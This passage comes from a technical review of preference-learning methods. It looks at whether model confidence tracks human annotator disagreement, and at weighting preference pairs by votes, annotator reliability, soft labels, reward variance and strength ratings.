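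Uncertainty based on native confidence had a Spearman correlation of −0.04 with human disagreement. Its AUROC for finding the most divisive quarter of the comments was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The spread over sub-questions had a correlation of 0.60 and an AUROC of 0.75. In one example, a commenter sarcastically thanks someone for demonstrating that they lack a functioning brain. The model gave a 96% probability that this was toxic, and 59% of raters agreed. Pair B, the condolence note, has similar values, with $p=0.95$ and $v=0.6$.

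The model's poor calibration may explain why native confidence failed. System One labels far too many comments toxic. When it gives a probability of 0.97, only 49% of raters on average consider the comment toxic, and at a probability of 0.5, only about 24% do. So the model is almost certain about many comments that split the raters, and least certain about comments that most raters consider harmless.

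This fault should matter less for a preference model that scores each response separately. Subtracting one score from the other cancels any tendency to score everything too high. If all the margins are too large by the same factor, the ranking of pairs by confidence doesn't change. So if confidence is also a poor guide to which preference pairs are contested, there must be another cause.

The spread over sub-questions tracks human disagreement only when the questions are suitable. The spread over the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets had an AUROC of 0.52, while every group of three toxicity questions scored higher. On 7,599 comments from a hate speech dataset, the spread over the toxicity questions also fell to 0.52, even though the model's main probability still had a correlation of 0.79 with the severity of the comments. To use this method, a trainer needs to know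 beforehand what people disagree about.

The formula would also need to change for a pair like B. A model could be confident that the short condolence note is more concise and equally confident that the longer one is warmer. Both answers have low entropy, so their average is also low, even though annotators disagree because they weigh concision and warmth differently. A measure for such pairs would have to detect that the answers favour different responses.

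### Specialist classifiers and the effect of the sample

Yadav compared several models on the 435 comments that all of them had scored. The table gives the AUROC for finding divisive comments.

| Model | Training on toxicity labels | Native confidence | Spread over sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System One | general model | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| gpt-oss-120b | general model | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| Detoxify, original version | a different comment dataset | 0.645 | 0.605 |
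| HateBERT, fine-tuned | Civil Comments | 0.700 | not available |
| Perspective | Civil Comments | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| Detoxify, "unbiased" version | Civil Comments | 0.773 | 0.741 |

The specialist classifiers' native confidence tracks human disagreement much better, and the sub-questions don't improve on it. Their training probably explains this. When a classifier learns from many similar comments, some with a toxic majority and some without, it minimizes its loss by predicting an intermediate probability. By training on labels from the same raters, it learns where those raters' boundary lies. Yadav trained a simple logistic regression on word counts using only majority labels, and it reached about 0.70 on the full dataset in the same way.

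The three highest scores come from models trained on Civil Comments, possibly including the test comments, so these scores are probably too high. The original version of Detoxify is a fairer comparison because it was trained on other data, and its advantage over the general models is much smaller.

The results for System One also depend on the sample. Its native confidence had an AUROC of 0.46 on the full dataset and 0.56 on the 435 comments, half of which had a toxic majority. The spread's advantage shrank from 0.29 to 0.045. If a quarter of the 435 comments count as divisive, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so the smaller advantage could be due to chance. An AUROC measured on one mixture of easy and divisive items may not hold on another.

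Native confidence was more useful for choosing which comments a moderator should check. Yadav treated leaving a toxic comment up as five times as bad as removing a harmless one. Choosing the comments with the least native confidence reduced the weighted error, while choosing those with the highest spread was about as good as choosing at random. The success of native confidence was partly luck, because under this weighting removal becomes the better option once about 17% of raters consider a comment toxic, and the model's probability of 0.5 happens to correspond to a similar share.

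### Evidence in favour of the proxy

Disagreement between different models is a better guide to human disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. The three authors and 13 language models labelled the same texts using the same written instructions. The paper measures disagreement among the models as $2s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of models that answer yes. This is 0 when all models agree, 0.26 when they split eleven to two, and at most 0.5.

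In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more overall, the average rose from 0.075 on texts where they were unanimous to 0.250 on texts where they split. In the other seven, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. Most individual models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on the texts that divided people. Repeated runs of one model can also help identify ambiguous texts, but how well they do so varies.

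Much of this shared disagreement may come from vague instructions. For one of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer rules, and agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People and models that follow the same vague rule are likely to have trouble with the same texts. But clearer instructions would not settle an argument about family duty unless they told annotators which value to put first. The method also requires several models to judge every item, which takes more computation than reading one model's probabilities.

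Some evidence supports using a single model. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to state a probability for each possible label on texts from two datasets. BABE has 3,575 news sentences, each of which five people judged as factual, opinionated or mixed. The other dataset has 2,974 possibly hateful comments. Wang and Li grouped the texts by the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and computed human agreement within each group.

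On the news sentences, human agreement rose as Luna's and Sonnet 5's probabilities became more concentrated. For Qwen3-32B, the relationship was weaker and did not always go in the same direction. On the hate speech data, the group with the most concentrated probabilities had the highest human agreement for all three models, but the intermediate groups showed no consistent pattern. Very concentrated probabilities are therefore a fairly good sign that people agree, while intermediate values are harder to interpret.

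Wang and Li also found that, for every model on both datasets, the model's full probabilities were closer to the human votes than its single most likely label was. This is an easy test to pass, since a single label cannot match a split vote.

### Moral dilemmas, emotions and sexism

Models do worse on questions that divide people more sharply. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. It contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. A language model rewrote the posts to remove their forum style, and the researchers kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. They asked ten language models for as many judgments of each dilemma as people had given.

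The researchers compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that did. The best single models, from OpenAI, were off by 0.25 on average, and a mixture of all the models was off by 0.22. Both were accurate where people nearly all agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the errors rose to about 0.34 for the best single models and 0.30 for the mixture. If people are split 50 to 50, an error of 0.34 means the model's answers are split 84 to 16. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time.

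Pair E, about giving up a job to care for a parent, resembles these dilemmas. Given these results, a model could plausibly be confident about such a pair while three people in ten held the other view. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common human values.

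For emotion labels, language models' uncertainty has a weak positive correlation with human disagreement. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou et al., 2026) sampled 40 answers from each of four language models for each of 2,000 Reddit comments, which three to five people had each labelled with one or more of 28 categories. The entropy of the models' answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the human labels. A small RoBERTa model trained on the dataset reached 0.47. It may have seen some of the test comments in training, which would inflate its score, but the pattern matches that of the specialist toxicity classifiers.

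Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for sexism detection. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged each comment, and they disagreed on 34% of them. Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of the three would call each comment sexist, and averaged its answers over three runs. Using how close the average was to the middle to identify the comments people disagreed on gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.62, depending on the dialect. A simple word-count model scored 0.59 to 0.60. No method could get an AUROC close to 1 with only three votes per comment, but a large language model should at least beat word counts if its uncertainty reflects human disagreement.

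The models' errors tracked annotator disagreement more closely than their uncertainty did. GPT-5.6 Terra and the Arabic classifiers trained on majority labels were wrong on 30–45% of the split comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a two-to-one majority could easily have gone the other way with different annotators. In preference-pair terms, contested items also tend to be hard, so a weight based on a model's mistakes will affect many of them even if the model's confidence does not help identify them.

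### Reasoning models

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared two ways to estimate annotator disagreement with a language model. One was to sample ten answers and tally them, and the other was to ask the model directly what share of annotators would say yes. The direct question matched the variance of the human votes better in 95% of 120 comparisons. This is evidence against using a model's uncertainty as a proxy for human disagreement, because only the sampled answers measure that uncertainty. The direct question asks for a prediction about people, which a model can make even when its own answer never changes.

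The same study found that asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step before answering generally improved their estimates. DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which learn to reason by training on problems with checkable answers, did worse. On items that strongly divided people, they beat comparable chat models in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely brought a significant improvement. In 40 examples that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models usually reasoned as if every annotator would apply the guidelines in the same way. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

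Ni and colleagues also explain how a model can be well calibrated and still miss disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators choose one label and 40% choose the other. If calibration is measured against the majority label, a model that predicts that label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, even though its confidence doesn't reflect the 60/40 split. Training on a single recorded winner per pair encourages the same kind of certainty.

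### Preference pairs

The most direct test on preference pairs comes from an older paper, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024. It studied two datasets that record each annotator's vote. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

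Three of the researchers then examined 50 such pairs from each dataset and recorded the causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
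| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

At least in these small samples, most divided pairs therefore reflect real disagreement, not just labelling mistakes. Pair B, where annotators compare a short note with a longer one, shows the most common cause of disagreement. The last row is closer to noise, since some annotators may have missed the error.

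Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. For models that give each response a single score, they measured confidence as the distance of the preference probability from one half, which should be lower for pairs that divided annotators. They also tested two large public reward models on MultiPref. The AUROC here is for detecting pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

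| Reward model | Labels used in training | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | public model | 0.494 | not tested |
| Nemotron, 70B | public model | 0.400 | not tested |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | majority label | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 8B | every vote | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings, 8B | every rating | not applicable | 0.648 |

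All the single-score models were slightly worse than chance. One reason is that people can agree two responses are about equally good. The Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels from MultiPref gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed on a winner, but only 0.66 when most of them called the pair a tie. Low confidence was partly a sign of indifference, which a single score per response cannot separate from strong disagreement because both should make the difference between the two scores close to zero.

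The last two models in the table can represent the difference. One predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward, so a response that some people love and others hate gets a high variance. The other predicts how many annotators would give the response each rating from 1 to 5. Both detect divided pairs better than chance. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also predicts a distribution of rewards, and finds that the distribution has several peaks more often as human ratings diverge.

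Language models acting as judges did not reliably identify pairs that divided people either. Zhang and colleagues used a standard judging prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge chose a winner in 73.8% of the divided pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, it chose a winner less often in the divided pairs, as expected (57.3% versus 64.6%).

Ni and colleagues also found weak results on HelpSteer2. When they asked models directly about annotators' votes, the correlation between predicted and actual variance, averaged over model sizes, was 0.10 to 0.18, compared with 0.36 to 0.42 on a hate speech dataset. The best single result on HelpSteer2 was 0.23. On HelpSteer2 pairs that strongly divided annotators, the best model's predictions were off by 0.18 on average. The minority share in these pairs was always between one third and one half, so always guessing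 one half would have been off by at most 0.17.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares model scores with average human scores and finds that the correlation is mostly lower on the examples people dispute most. This means a reward model's ranking also deserves less trust on these examples, although the finding is about accuracy, not uncertainty.

These preference studies do test confidence, but for ordinary reward models, the contested pairs could not be identified from the model's confidence. None of the studies tests the token entropy that MallowsPO uses.

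### Training uncertainty to match votes

A trainer can bring a model's uncertainty closer to human disagreement by making disagreement part of the training target. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, did this for sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language, using datasets with three to six votes per item. Their model gives a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Training has two stages:

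1. The model learns from examples of all three outputs. Items with high agreement count more when it learns the label, and items with low agreement count more when it learns to explain why people might disagree.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards good explanations and a confidence close to the vote share. If 70% of annotators chose a label, the reward for confidence is highest when the model also gives that label 70%.

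For the 8B version of Qwen-3, the correlation between the model's probabilities and the vote shares rose from 0.34 to 0.70 on sarcasm and from 0.58 to 0.75 on offensive language. This correlation also improves when the model gets more labels right, and ordinary fine-tuning on majority labels raised it to 0.61 on sarcasm and 0.63 on offensive language. The votes account for the rest of the gain, and they also brought the probabilities closer to the vote shares. On sarcasm, the average error fell from 0.22 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.15 with the full method.

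The improvement hardly carried over to other tasks. A model trained on sentiment votes reached 0.36 on sarcasm, compared with 0.34 before training. A model trained on sarcasm votes fell from 0.58 to 0.53 on offensive language. Lu and colleagues stress that the method still did better than most alternatives on new tasks, but these results suggest that much of what a model learns about disagreement is specific to the task.

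Training on vote shares can also make a model less certain about everything. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic classifiers on soft labels. Compared with majority labels, soft labels brought predictions closer to the votes on split comments in seven of eight tests, but moved them farther from the votes on unanimous comments in six. The AUROC for finding split comments rose by at most 0.039. A weight based on these predictions would therefore shift for all items without identifying the contested ones much better.

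All these methods use the human votes that model uncertainty was supposed to replace. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which also estimates a variance for each reward, builds its soft labels from four preference datasets with several annotations per comparison. The best argument for such training is that only part of the data needs votes. Zhang and colleagues argue that training a model to recognize pairs that divide annotators costs less than collecting several votes on every pair. A trainer could collect votes on a few thousand pairs, fit a predictor to them and apply it to the rest.

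Such a predictor could separate pair D, the wrong sum, from pair E, the minority view on family duty, but only if it were accurate enough to distinguish a vote share of 0.1 from one of 0.3. It would also learn the views of whichever annotators voted. In MultiPref, half of the votes on each pair come from crowdworkers and half from experts, and *Whose Gold?* finds substantial disagreement between the two groups on the same pairs.

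Current predictors are far from this accuracy on preference pairs. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on human vote shares. On hate speech and emotions, the correlation between predicted and actual vote variance ranged from 0.25 to 0.55. On a random sample of HelpSteer2 pairs, it was 0.00 for one model and 0.02 for the other. For now, votes are most useful on the pairs that annotators voted on, where a trainer can turn them directly into weights or soft labels.

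## Weights from annotators' votes and strength ratings

When several annotators have judged the same pair, a trainer can measure their disagreement directly. The simplest weight is the majority's lead, $|2v-1|$, where $v$ is the share of votes for one of the two responses. It is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a six-to-four vote and 0 for an even split. The trainer takes the majority's choice as the winner and uses the lead as an outside weight.

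The table compares this agreement weight with a soft label, which uses the vote share as the training target. A positive push favours the response the dataset originally recorded as the winner, and a negative push favours the other.

| Pair | v | Winner by majority | Agreement weight | Weighted push | Push with a soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Canberra) | 1.0 | as recorded | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
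| B (condolence) | 0.6 | as recorded | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.35 |
| C (Swahili) | 1.0 | as recorded | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D (wrong sum) | 0.1 | reversed | 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| E (family duty) | 0.3 | reversed | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.25 |

Majority aggregation reverses the labels of both D and E. For D, this corrects the slip, and the corrected pair keeps a high weight. For E, it replaces a sincere minority view with its opposite. The model already gives that view a probability of only 0.05, and training slowly lowers it further. A soft label would raise the probability toward 0.3.

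For B, the agreement weight cuts DPO's update to a fifth of its size, but the update still increases a margin that is already too large, whereas the soft label reduces the margin.

The two losses are closely related. If $v$ is the majority's share, the soft-label loss can be written as

$$-(2v-1)\log\sigma(m)-(1-v)\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The first term is the agreement-weighted loss. When a panel of ten splits six to four, agreement weighting cancels four votes from each side and trains on the remaining two. The soft label also keeps the eight cancelled votes, which make up the second term and pull the preference probability back toward one half. At the start of training, when every $p$ is 0.5, these eight votes have no effect and the two methods give the same gradient. The gradients differ more as the margins grow.

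### Estimating which annotators are reliable

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each annotator's reliability and use it to choose both the winner and the weight. They assume that every pair has a hidden true preference, which is response A, response B or a tie. Each annotator has a table of nine probabilities, called a confusion matrix, for how often the annotator votes A, B or tie when the truth is A, B or tie. The trainer knows neither the truths nor the matrices, so the method estimates them in turn:

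1. Using the current matrices, it computes the probability of each possible truth for every pair from the votes.
2. Using those probabilities, it re-estimates the matrices and the overall frequency of each truth.
3. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. An annotator's reliability is then the average probability of voting correctly over the three possible truths.

The most probable truth becomes the pair's label. If that is a tie, the pair leaves the training set. For the remaining pairs, the method ignores individual tie votes, counts each other vote in proportion to its annotator's reliability, and computes the entropy $H$ of the resulting split in bits. The outside weight is

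$$w=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda}+1\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 by default. This weight varies much less than $|2v-1|$. As written, it runs only from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote, with 0.51 for six to four and 0.74 for nine to one.

A pair can also get a low weight even when its estimated label is probably correct. Suppose two annotators who are right 80% of the time choose A and two who are right 60% of the time choose B. Ignoring ties, the estimated probability that A is better is 0.88. But the reliability-weighted split is only 57 to 43, so the pair gets a weight of 0.51, which is almost the lowest possible.

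Reliability here means agreement with the estimated truth, which is computed from the votes. An annotator who sincerely puts family duty first will often vote against that estimate, and the low reliability score then reduces the annotator's influence on every pair, including pairs about arithmetic. Huang and colleagues describe the hidden preference as a statistical summary that is not meant to force a single correct answer, but the calculation treats every departure from it as an error.

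### What the reliability experiments found

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MultiPref, which has votes from 227 annotators, and on HelpSteer2, which does not identify its annotators. For HelpSteer2, they used each vote's position in the record in place of an annotator ID. This works only if votes in the same position tend to come from similar annotators. Estimated reliability averaged 0.65 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2. The lowest estimates on MultiPref were mainly for annotators who had judged very few pairs.

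The method improved 32 of 36 results across DPO, SimPO and IPO, with both models, both datasets and three measures. With Llama-3 and DPO on MultiPref, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.55% to 38.30%. On HelpSteer2 it rose from 28.78% to 31.82%, but the model had scored 30.28% before any preference training, so part of that gain only reversed the drop caused by DPO without the method. The runs used one random seed.

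Ablations on MultiPref separate the new labels from the weight.

| Labels | Weight | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | none | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Majority | agreement weight | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Reliability-based | none | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Reliability-based | agreement weight | 38.30% | 46.6% |
| Reliability-based | 1 − H, without the tanh | 35.54% | not reported |

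Most of the gain comes from choosing labels by reliability and dropping the estimated ties, and the weight adds about one point to that. The results favour mild weights over strong ones. The plain weight $1-H$, which falls to zero for an even split, eliminates the AlpacaEval gain. Huang and colleagues explain that it makes the weights low overall and so weakens training. The best AlpacaEval score, 39.08%, came from $\lambda=3$, where the weights vary only between 0.5 and 0.66, although the Arena-Hard score was higher with $\lambda=1$.

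Dropping a pair is a stronger step than down-weighting it. Simple aggregation labels 12% of pairs as ties in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, while the reliability estimate labels 29% and 32% as ties, respectively. Dropping these ties leaves a MultiPref training set 19% smaller than the one left by simple aggregation. Huang and colleagues report that training time per epoch also falls by 19%, which they attribute to cleaner, better-weighted data, but the smaller dataset is enough to explain the drop.

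The method keeps some evenly split pairs. For example, four annotators split two to two over advice on keeping food warm, and the method still marked one response as the winner. Whether it keeps such a pair, and which response wins, depends on which annotators happened to vote.

MultiPref annotators also reported how confident they were, a much simpler human measure of uncertainty. Removing the 4% of votes marked as unsure or as guesses raised the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the full method's gain. The AlpacaEval score improved by only half a point.

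### Soft labels keep the split as a target

The argument for soft labels is that a 60:40 split can be the right answer and not a blurred view of one. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, make this case for classification. They compared training on all votes with training on the majority label for three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and classifying ambiguous images. Accuracy stayed the same on two tasks and rose on the first. The distance between the model's predictions and the human votes, measured by KL divergence, fell by 13%, 16% and 32%. (The paper's abstract gives 32% as the average, but its table shows that figure only for the images.)

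*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that predicting annotators' votes accurately can conflict with writing good responses. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, the training data clustered around one action with a low reward and one with a high reward. Soft-label training reproduced the preferences accurately but made a low-reward action the most likely, while DPO shifted probability toward the high rewards. Accurate preference probabilities can therefore still lead to worse responses, because generation often follows a model's most likely output.

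The paper's alternative uses $2v-1$ as an inside scale, so an evenly split pair has no effect and a unanimous pair has its usual effect. This did better than soft labels in tests on summaries, dialogue and planning, particularly when many labels had only moderate confidence. But the labels came from the language model PaLM 2-L, so the tests contain no human disagreement. The scale also has the late reversal common to inside scales. For pair B, with a scale of 0.2 and the same $\beta$, the push at $p=0.95$ is 0.07, compared with 0.05 for DPO.

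A soft label sets the target for the implicit reward margin, which is relative to the reference model. A label of 0.5, for example, returns the pair to the reference model's own ratio between the two responses' probabilities. A label of 0.6 therefore does not make the model write the short condolence note 60% of the time, and a trainer who wants responses in proportion to votes needs more than soft labels.

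### Reward models that predict a variance

An ordinary reward model cannot distinguish sharp disagreement from indifference, and soft labels do not change this, because they too express disagreement only as a smaller margin. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every MultiPref vote instead of the majority label, the average probability of the higher-scored response fell to 0.58 on tied pairs, but also to 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed.

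A Gaussian reward model keeps the two cases apart by giving each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60:40 split can now come from a small difference in quality with little spread in opinion, or from a large difference with much spread.

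Preferences alone cannot determine these means and standard deviations. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that doubling all of them leaves every preference probability unchanged. It therefore adds two labels per response, called anchors, which record whether the response passes a low and a high quality threshold. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response that passes them with probabilities of 84% and 16% has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With probabilities of 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

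For a 3B model trained on MultiPref, anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, to 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for a Gaussian model without anchors. Ordinary reward models reached 71.7% with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of the ordinary model with soft labels, although anchors helped on that benchmark for two other training sets. The anchor labels came from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and none of the baselines received them, so some of the gain may come from DeepSeek's judgment of quality and not from modelling disagreement.

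The predicted variance is also useful after training. When the reward model was used to choose the best of several responses, subtracting a penalty for high variance improved the choices, as scored by a separate reward model. The penalty steers the output away from responses that divide people, so its effect is closer to down-weighting than to preserving both sides.

### How far three or five votes can be trusted

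All of these methods need an estimate of the vote share, and most panels are small. If a share $v$ of the population prefers one response, an estimate from $n$ independent votes has a standard error of $\sqrt{v(1-v)/n}$. When $v$ is 60%, the standard error is about 28 percentage points with 3 votes, 22 with 5, and 15 with 10.

| Votes | Standard error of the share | Chance that the majority is wrong | Average agreement weight (true value 0.2) |
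|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 40% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 35% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 32% | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.23 |

Suppose each pair is weighted by the gap between its two responses' shares of the vote. If 60% of all annotators would prefer one response, the correct weight is 0.2. A panel of three annotators agrees unanimously on this pair 28% of the time, which gives it the full weight of 1, and its average weight is 0.52. A pair that would split annotators 90–10 gets an average weight of 0.82, close to the correct 0.8. Small panels therefore make contested and settled pairs look more alike than they are. For the 60–40 pair, reducing the standard error of the vote share to 0.05 would take 96 votes.

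Soft labels have the same random error on each pair as agreement weights, but they are not biased upward. The estimated vote shares are correct on average, even with one vote per pair, so their errors can cancel across similar pairs. The agreement weight takes an absolute value, which turns errors in either direction into extra apparent agreement.

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used an image dataset to compare training on soft labels with training on one recorded vote per image, drawn at random for each pass through the data. The two methods have the same expected loss. With five votes per image, random votes gave predictions closer to the full human distribution, with a loss of 0.560 compared with 0.586. The difference disappeared with all the votes, about 50 per image. The five-vote comparison used only five random seeds. Training ran for 200 passes, and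 keeping each drawn label for ten passes raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.605. Preference training usually makes only a few passes, so a model would see few of each pair's votes and might fit those too closely.

Collecting repeated votes also means labelling fewer pairs. MultiPref contains 41,844 votes on 10,461 pairs, and the same effort could have labelled four times as many pairs once. Soft-label training could use single votes on more pairs instead, since single votes already give the right target on average. An agreement weight needs repeated votes, because with one vote every pair has a weight of 1. Singh and colleagues argue that data with repeated votes are scarce mainly because the field has settled on single labels. They recommend several annotators as the default for subjective tasks, while accepting that this is usually more expensive.

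*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists cheaper sources of soft scores: asking a language model judge repeatedly, asking it for a number, reading its probabilities for each verdict, or converting a reward model's scores. These sources have the problem described in the previous section, which is that models are often confident about pairs that people disagree on.

### Strength ratings and a learned prompt scale

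Annotators can also give more information per judgment by rating how much better the preferred response is. HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with 36,299 usable pairs, has strength ratings from 1 to 3. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked whether these ratings predict agreement between annotators. They took cases where all the annotators but one preferred the same response and looked at the remaining vote. That vote agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their average strength rating was low, and every time when it was high. So strength carries some information about certainty, at least where most annotators already agree.

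Their method, UNM-DPO, turns the rating $k$ into a required margin and adds a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt. The main version has the loss

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{m-k}{q(x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, with $q=1$, a rating of 1 gives a push of 0.73 and a rating of 3 gives 0.95, compared with 0.50 under DPO. A larger $q$ softens the loss around the required margin without changing that margin. The method keeps $q$ between 0.5 and 2 and sets the geometric mean of $q$ over the training prompts to 1.

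A single comparison cannot determine $q$. Suppose the value inside $\sigma$ is known to be 0.5 for a pair with a rating of 1. The margin could be 1.5 with $q=1$, or 2 with $q=2$. A second comparison of the same responses with a rating of 3 would distinguish these cases, because the value would be −1.5 if $q=1$ and −0.5 if $q=2$. Khorasani and colleagues prove a general condition for when several comparisons suffice. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 data meet this condition by comparing different responses, and none in HelpSteer2 do. Even for those 12 prompts, the dataset contains ratings, not the values inside $\sigma$.

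They therefore pool information across prompts:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups, with $q$ fixed at 1.
2. Use each pilot to compute margins for the group it did not train on.
3. Fit one small network that predicts $q$ from features of the prompt, choosing the scales that minimize the loss on these margins.
4. Freeze the network and train the final model with its scales.

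A margin above the required value favours a smaller $q$ and one below it a larger $q$, so the scale is large for the kinds of prompt on which the pilots fall short of the human ratings. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because people disagree, but also because the task is hard or the pilots are poor at it. The scale therefore partly measures the pilots' errors, even though the method starts from human ratings.

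### How much the scale contributes

The best-performing version also divides each response's log probability ratio by its length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained this way had a win rate of 68.00% against a DPO-trained model on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.31% on another 800, with the Skywork reward model as judge and ties counted as half a win. Khorasani and colleagues chose this version using the 400 prompts, so the result on the other 800 is the better test.

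| Version, all with strength margins | Wins over DPO, 400 prompts | Wins over DPO, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant scale | 58.13% | 54.75% |
| Learned scale | 59.38% | 55.81% |
| Constant scale, length-normalized | 62.00% | 56.56% |
| Learned scale, length-normalized | 68.00% | 65.31% |

On the 800 prompts, most of the gain appears only when the learned scale and length normalization are combined. The learned scale adds 1 point without length normalization and nearly 9 points with it, while length normalization adds 2 points when the scale is constant. When the two length-normalized models were compared directly, the one with the learned scale had a win rate of 57.69% (95% confidence interval 54.31% to 61.00%). On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 21.62%, compared with 17.83% for the constant scale and 16.39% for DPO.

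Khorasani and colleagues show that, without length normalization, a prompt whose responses vary more in length can get a larger scale even if nothing else differs. This is a plausible cause of the interaction, but the table doesn't test it cleanly, because the 8B model without length normalization used a scale fitted to 1B pilots. With a 1B final model and no length normalization, the learned scale raised wins on the 800 prompts from 50.62% to 55.88%. All the main results come from one training seed.

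### Predicting disagreement from the text

In an earlier version, Khorasani and colleagues tried to learn the scale from annotators' disagreement. For each HelpSteer3 pair, they counted the votes in six categories, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, and added half a vote to each category to smooth the counts. They then trained small networks to predict the entropy of the smoothed votes, rescaled to lie between 0 and $\log 2$, either from the prompt alone or from features of the prompt and both responses. Each network made predictions only for prompts outside its training data.

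Over 36,299 comparisons, the correlation between prediction and target was 0.015 for the prompt and 0.027 for the pair, so a linear fit explains less than 0.1% of the variation in either case.

However, the target is a poor measure of how contested a preference is. Three annotators who prefer the same response with strengths of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same entropy as three who disagree about which response is better, as long as each vote falls in a different category. With three votes, the smoothing also adds three imaginary ones, so the target is 0.52 when the real votes are identical and 0.64 when all three differ. Few of these pairs seem to be contested, since the figures from the strength check imply that only about 5% of the pairs in it had one annotator who disagreed with the others about which response was better. Most of the variation in the target probably comes from how strongly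 annotators preferred a response rather than which one they preferred.

Khorasani and colleagues call the association very weak and say that the result does not test the scale against true annotation noise. It also does not rule out that other features or estimators could predict disagreement. The networks used small, fixed summaries of the text. A whole language model trained on votes might predict disagreement better, though the small models that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on vote shares failed to do so on HelpSteer2.

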